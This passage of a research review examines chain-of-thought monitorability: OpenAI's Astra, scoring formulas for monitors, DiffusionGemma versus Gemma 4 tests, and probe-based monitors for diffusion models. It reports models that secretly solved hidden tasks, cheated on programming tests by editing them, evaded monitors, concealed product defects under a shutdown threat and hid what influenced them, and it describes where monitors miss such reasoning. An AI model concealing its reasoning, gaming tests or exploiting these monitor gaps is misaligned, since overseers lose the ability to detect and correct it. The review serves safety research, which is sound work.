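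The bounded-depth argument held up better on harder tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it worked on software. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always detected this. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. However, the monitor was checking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to recognise than a harmful plan made of ordinary-looking steps.

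Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra's reasoning became less informative. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) says OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited their use of looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model larger could also reduce how much it needs to write.

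OpenAI's researchers have rejected the architectural explanation. In the system card, they say they are "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the increase in control over the chain of thought, but they don't say this about monitorability in general. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first-named author, did so in a statement for OpenAI, attributing the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or to training directly on the chain of thought.

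*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the drop but argues that the drop is too large for capability to be the only cause. It estimates that past trends would have put Astra's score on the mathematics test at 5 to 9 minutes. Reinforcement learning also increased Astra's control over its reasoning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that such training reduced models' control. The essay suggests that training data may have contributed, because it now includes many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

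MBaert tested models on long chains of simple arithmetic without written reasoning. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. After MBaert changed the tasks to block statistical shortcuts, Astra still handled about three times as many steps as any other model tested. Astra may have more hidden depth than Pachocki's statement suggests, or it may use a similar depth much more efficiently. It is unclear from the statement whether the figure applies to a single token or to a whole text, which makes a large difference if the model shares its cache between loops.

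Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear. They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models without contradicting Pachocki's statement, because those models may have been no deeper than GPT-4. OpenAI could settle the question of Astra's depth without revealing its design by publishing that depth, measured over a whole text, as a multiple of a public model's. To find out whether looping caused the drop in monitorability, OpenAI would also need to train comparable models with and without loops.

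## What monitors detect when they read the output

Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. Researchers test monitorability more directly by giving a model's output to a monitor, usually another language model, and counting what it catches and misses. A high score doesn't mean the written reasoning is faithful, or even that a person could follow it.

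### Faithful, legible and monitorable

Reasoning is legible if a reader can understand it, whether or not it is true. The invented examples below involve a coding agent that sometimes edits the tests instead of fixing the program. In each example, the agent's reasoning has only one of the three properties.

| Property | What the agent writes when it edits the tests |
|---|---|
| Faithful | A private shorthand in which it works out the edit. The shorthand drives the decision, but no monitor can decode it. |
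| Legible | Clear English about repairing the program, with no sign of the edit. |
| Monitorable | Garbled text that plays no part in the decision but is always unusually long. A monitor that has learned this pattern catches the edit. |

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model openly wrote that it was relying on a misleading cue in the question's metadata, and the monitor accepted this as a reasonable use of the information. In another case, the model mentioned a cue in its reasoning but gave a different justification in its reply, and the monitor still caught it.

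Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation experimentally in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They first had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Removing an internal direction linked to identifying flaws changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning reflected the computation. But a jury of three OpenAI models gave the analyses exactly the right grade only 42% of the time, even though it had the reference answers. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury accepted a fluent account of a memory overflow that couldn't happen.

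Their other experiment added a false expert endorsement to factual questions. A monitor identified all 11 answers that the endorsement had changed and all 11 that it hadn't. However, the changed answers were all wrong and the others were all right, so a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well. We therefore can't tell from the monitor's success whether the reasoning was faithful.

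*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a monitor can fail: the reasoning omits the relevant information, the reasoning contains it in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor misjudges clear reasoning. A better monitor would help with misjudgments, but it can't recover information that the model never wrote down.

### How the tests score a monitor

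Several later papers use the tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues published in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). As Engels and colleagues describe them, there are three types:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to infer that the change influenced the model.
- Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways, such as by applying a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of one of them.
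- Outcome-property tests use situations where the result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of this.

The basic score is the squared geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. The monitor's score is TPR × TNR, so a monitor that flags 80 of 100 runs with cheating and clears 90 of 100 honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, and flagging everything or nothing scores zero. Plain accuracy would be misleading because if only 5% of runs involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

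False alarms are a problem. Yang and colleagues estimated that in 54.7% of cases, their monitor flagged Qwen3-14B even though the model had resisted the misleading cue. They got this figure by multiplying two overall rates, so it is accurate only if the monitor flags the model equally often whether or not the model resists the cue.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of responses that give the hinted answer with and without the hint, and let r be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. The formula in *OwlSight* (2026) amounts to

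$$\text{TPR} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{r}{(p_1 - p_0)/p_1}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 responses with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of the 60, or two thirds. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, its true-positive rate is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. The test measures the true-negative rate separately with and without the hint and takes the geometric mean of the two rates. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

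This calculation may overstate how much the monitor catches. Nobody knows which 40 answers the hint caused, so the 30 flagged answers might include all 20 that the model would have given anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the usual figure is an upper bound, and that collecting more samples may not close the gap between it and the true rate. It proposes reporting a lower bound as well.

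The score also depends on the monitor and what it can read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities, but a weak monitor still lowers the measured score. In *Value Leakage* (2026), scores were much lower for every model when the monitor saw only the reply to the user, not the reasoning.

### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

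Engels and colleagues ran the public part of the suite on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, giving the monitor each model's reasoning and reply. They could compare the models on only six of the 12 datasets.

| Type of test | Compared | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hints on two sets of science and mathematics questions; hints in code; a user who thinks the author of a story is in the wrong | Hints on competition mathematics; personal details that might bias advice; a story retold as the user's own; a user who thinks the author is in the right; a threat to delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge |
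| Process | Theorems needed in mathematics; theorems needed in physics | None |
| Outcome-property | None | Questions about a chart that the researchers had removed |

The five intervention datasets were dropped because at least one of the models didn't respond to the change enough. If a hint doesn't affect the answers, a monitor has nothing to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same suite to another model, handles this by using one set of responses to select the prompts where the intervention clearly works and a fresh set to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour prompts where the effect looked large by chance.

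The chart test checks whether a model lies about having completed the task. DiffusionGemma never lied, so a monitor had no lies to detect.

The two models scored similarly on the remaining six datasets. This is useful evidence that refinement hasn't made DiffusionGemma's reasoning much less informative about hints, opinions and theorems. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because the dropped datasets include the two most relevant tests, on lying about a task and hiding dangerous knowledge.

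DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on all the tests. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for this because developers can't set the length of either model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the difference should have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. With reasoning of equal length, it might therefore have scored higher than Gemma 4, but the experiment can't show this.

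The tests' most important limitation is that the models' answers were long. In DiffusionGemma, 5,000 tokens of reasoning fill about 20 canvases, and only finished text passes from one canvas to the next, so between canvases the model reasons from left to right like an autoregressive model. The tests therefore provide little evidence about reasoning that starts and ends inside one canvas, where DiffusionGemma can use a number and then overwrite it, as it did in the "Gold" example.

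### Training as a rival explanation

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 differ in training as well as in how they generate text. Several 2026 experiments found that training alone can greatly change monitorability, even when the model still generates text from left to right.

Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility, and they took the geometric mean of the two ratings. On graduate-level science questions, this fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for the ith chain and its output is

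$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to the output after its own chain of thought, p̄_i is the average probability it gives to the same output across all the chains for that prompt, and L_i is the output's length. If an output has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning but only 0.1 on average, the logarithm is log 5, or about 1.6. Reasoning that would fit any output equally well gets no reward. A penalty discourages the model from changing which output a given chain of thought leads to, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code. This training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

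The effect was larger in models that had learned to hide their reasoning:

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to cheat on programming tests and evade a monitor | Cheating caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents that led it to conceal product defects | Deception caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer reasoning doesn't explain these gains. Training Qwen to write equally long reasoning without the new reward raised the share of cheating caught to only 3.9%, and GPT-OSS's reasoning stayed about the same length. But both models also misbehaved less after training with the new reward, so the monitor had fewer and possibly different cases to catch.

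The GPT-OSS example is relevant to the dispute over GPT-6 Astra. The documents described a monitor and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment, but contained no examples of disguised reasoning. The model still learned to make its concealment harder to read.

Yang and colleagues found that shortening the reasoning made models more likely to hide what had influenced them, but *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) disputes that this is a general rule. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can improve monitorability without being designed to.

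This makes the DiffusionGemma result harder to interpret. Refinement might have made the model harder to monitor while the retraining and reinforcement learning made it easier, or the reverse, and the overall scores could still have been similar.

### A test inside one canvas

Engels and colleagues propose new tests in which DiffusionGemma reasons in fewer than 256 tokens, so all its reasoning fits on one canvas. These tests would show whether it is still as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 under that limit.

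The best version would give the same short problems, with the same limit on length, to Gemma 4, to DiffusionGemma writing left to right and to DiffusionGemma writing by refinement. DiffusionGemma uses the same weights in both modes, so its extra training couldn't explain a difference between them. The problems would have to be hard enough for the reasoning to matter but short enough to fit, and the hints would have to influence the model in both modes.

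If refinement scored lower, the researchers could also give the monitor the leading words from each draft. If this closed the gap, the missing evidence was in the drafts. If it didn't, the model may have done the reasoning inside the network, or the monitor may have been unable to interpret the drafts. This test would matter more with larger canvases, because a model could do more complex reasoning before finishing any text.

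### Monitors that use the denoising process

Some monitors already use information from between the denoising steps, though they mostly read numbers instead of drafts.

Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, built a detector for hallucinations in LLaDA and Dream. They had noticed that some false answers alternated with true ones during denoising, some came after a series of contradictory guesses, and others stayed the same throughout. TraceDet records the entropy of every position at every step. One small network selects the steps that seem informative, and another uses them to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. The training objective is

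$$\min\; -I(Y; A_{\text{sub}}) + \beta\, I(A; A_{\text{sub}})$$

where A is the full record, A_sub is the selected part, Y is whether the answer is false, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping useful steps, and the second discourages keeping everything. It worked best when it kept 20% to 30% of the steps.

Chang and colleagues compared TraceDet with seven other methods, which used the finished answers, repeated sampling or internal states. TraceDet beat the best of them by about 9 points on LLaDA and 11 on Dream, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Selecting steps contributed only a small part of this lead. The full method scored 72.0 on LLaDA and 80.8 on Dream, while a version that used all the steps scored 69.1 and 78.4. Averaging the entropy, with no training, scored 62.8 and 65.3. Each test set had only 200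 questions, and another language model labelled most of the answers, agreeing with human judges 84% to 90% of the time.

Weng and colleagues later did better on LLaDA without training, averaging 82.7, and about equally well on Dream, at 81.1. Giving extra weight to later steps raised the score on one set of questions only from 81.1 to 82.2. Most of the improvement came from counting a token's entropy only when the program commits that token, since averaging entropy over all positions scored 64.0 on the same questions.

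The best signal in this work, each token's entropy when the model commits to it, may not be specific to diffusion, because autoregressive models have it too. Weng and colleagues tested only diffusion models, however. *DynHD* (2026) relies more on the denoising process itself. It learns how uncertainty should develop for a given question and checks for departures from that pattern. All these methods could struggle when the model is confident in a false answer from start to finish.

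### Detecting unsafe requests

In *$D^2$-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the network's internal states to detect unsafe content in four versions of LLaDA. They argue for an external monitor because safety training alone leaves models open to attack.

At each denoising step, D²-Monitor averages the internal states over all positions and gives the result to a linear probe, a very simple classifier. The probe produces a number d_s, which is positive on one side of the boundary between safe and unsafe and negative on the other. A value close to zero means that the probe is unsure. The monitor counts these hesitation steps:

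$$n_\tau = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}[\,|d_s| < \tau\,]$$

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the values over six steps are 2.0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8. Steps 2 to 4 count as hesitation. If the limit is two, the monitor sends these three steps to a larger probe, which makes the final decision. When the count is within the limit, the monitor takes a majority vote of the simple probe's verdicts. The count is a good guide to difficulty, as the simple probe scored about 30 points lower on the most hesitant cases than on those without hesitation.

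The table gives results for the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B. The scores are F1, averaged over safe and unsafe prompts. F1 combines the share of cases in a class that a monitor finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right. The last column gives scores for monitors trained on WildGuardMix and tested on a dataset not used in their training.

| Monitor | Parameters | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, unseen |
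|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step | 4,000 | 86.6 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| Linear probe, average of all steps | 4,000 | 87.6 | 77.2 | 67.8 |
| LSTM, all steps in order | 2.57 million | 87.9 | 87.6 | 72.2 |
| D²-Monitor, attention version | up to 0.93 million on average | 89.3 | 90.1 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, a language model | about 1 billion | 89.9 | 90.4 | 80.4 |

D²-Monitor beat all eight probe-based methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison, usually with far fewer computing resources than the more complex ones needed. For a simple probe, using all the steps was only slightly better than using the last step alone, and on one of the other LLaDA models it was slightly worse. Llama Guard, which reads text, was clearly better on unfamiliar data.

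The bigger problem is that the labels describe the users' prompts, not the model's answers. An ordinary classifier can check the prompts before denoising begins. These results therefore don't show that D²-Monitor can detect when a model is about to produce a harmful answer. Testing that would require labels on the finished answers, including harmful answers to benign prompts.

### When a monitor can intervene

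A monitor can read a left-to-right model's text as it appears and stop it in the middle of a sentence, but the user may already have seen the beginning. A block diffusion model delivers a whole block at once, so a monitor has no finished text to read until the block is done. It can still inspect the states between steps and stop the block before the user sees any of it.

A company can get similar protection for an autoregressive model by holding back text until a monitor has checked it. At the speeds the DiffusionGemma Team measured, Gemma 4 takes about 0.84 seconds to write 256 tokens and DiffusionGemma about 0.17, so checking whole blocks causes less delay with DiffusionGemma. Checking every step is harder, because DiffusionGemma takes 12 to 16 steps per canvas and each step lasts only 11 to 14 milliseconds. A small probe could plausibly keep up, but a large language model reading each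 draft would probably slow generation.

Checking more often also creates more chances for a false alarm. With 14 checks per canvas and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, up to 13% of harmless canvases would trigger an alarm if the errors were independent. Successive drafts are similar, so the real figure should be lower, and a majority vote would reduce it further. Stopping as soon as a harmful sentence appears in a draft would also block some answers that would have been fine, because the model might have removed the sentence a few steps later. Waiting for the finished block avoids this, but the monitor should still keep the draft, since it may be the only evidence of text the model generated and then removed.

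Timing matters less for agents. A command has no effect until the program runs it, so a monitor can check it first, whatever order the model wrote it in.

How much compute a monitor needs depends mostly on what it reads. TraceDet took 148 seconds for 100 answers, compared with 468 to 801 seconds for methods that require repeated sampling, though one probe of the internal states took only 141. Liu and colleagues could send fewer cases to their larger probe and lose less than 0.8 points on ToxicChat. Having a language model read every draft takes far more compute, since the drafts usually contain at least 12 times as many tokens as the answer.

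These low-compute monitors need token probabilities or internal states, which a company may not share with outsiders. Even with Dream, whose weights are public, Chang and colleagues couldn't get stable enough probabilities to run two of the methods they wanted to compare. An outside auditor who receives only finished text must use the kind of monitor Engels and colleagues tested.
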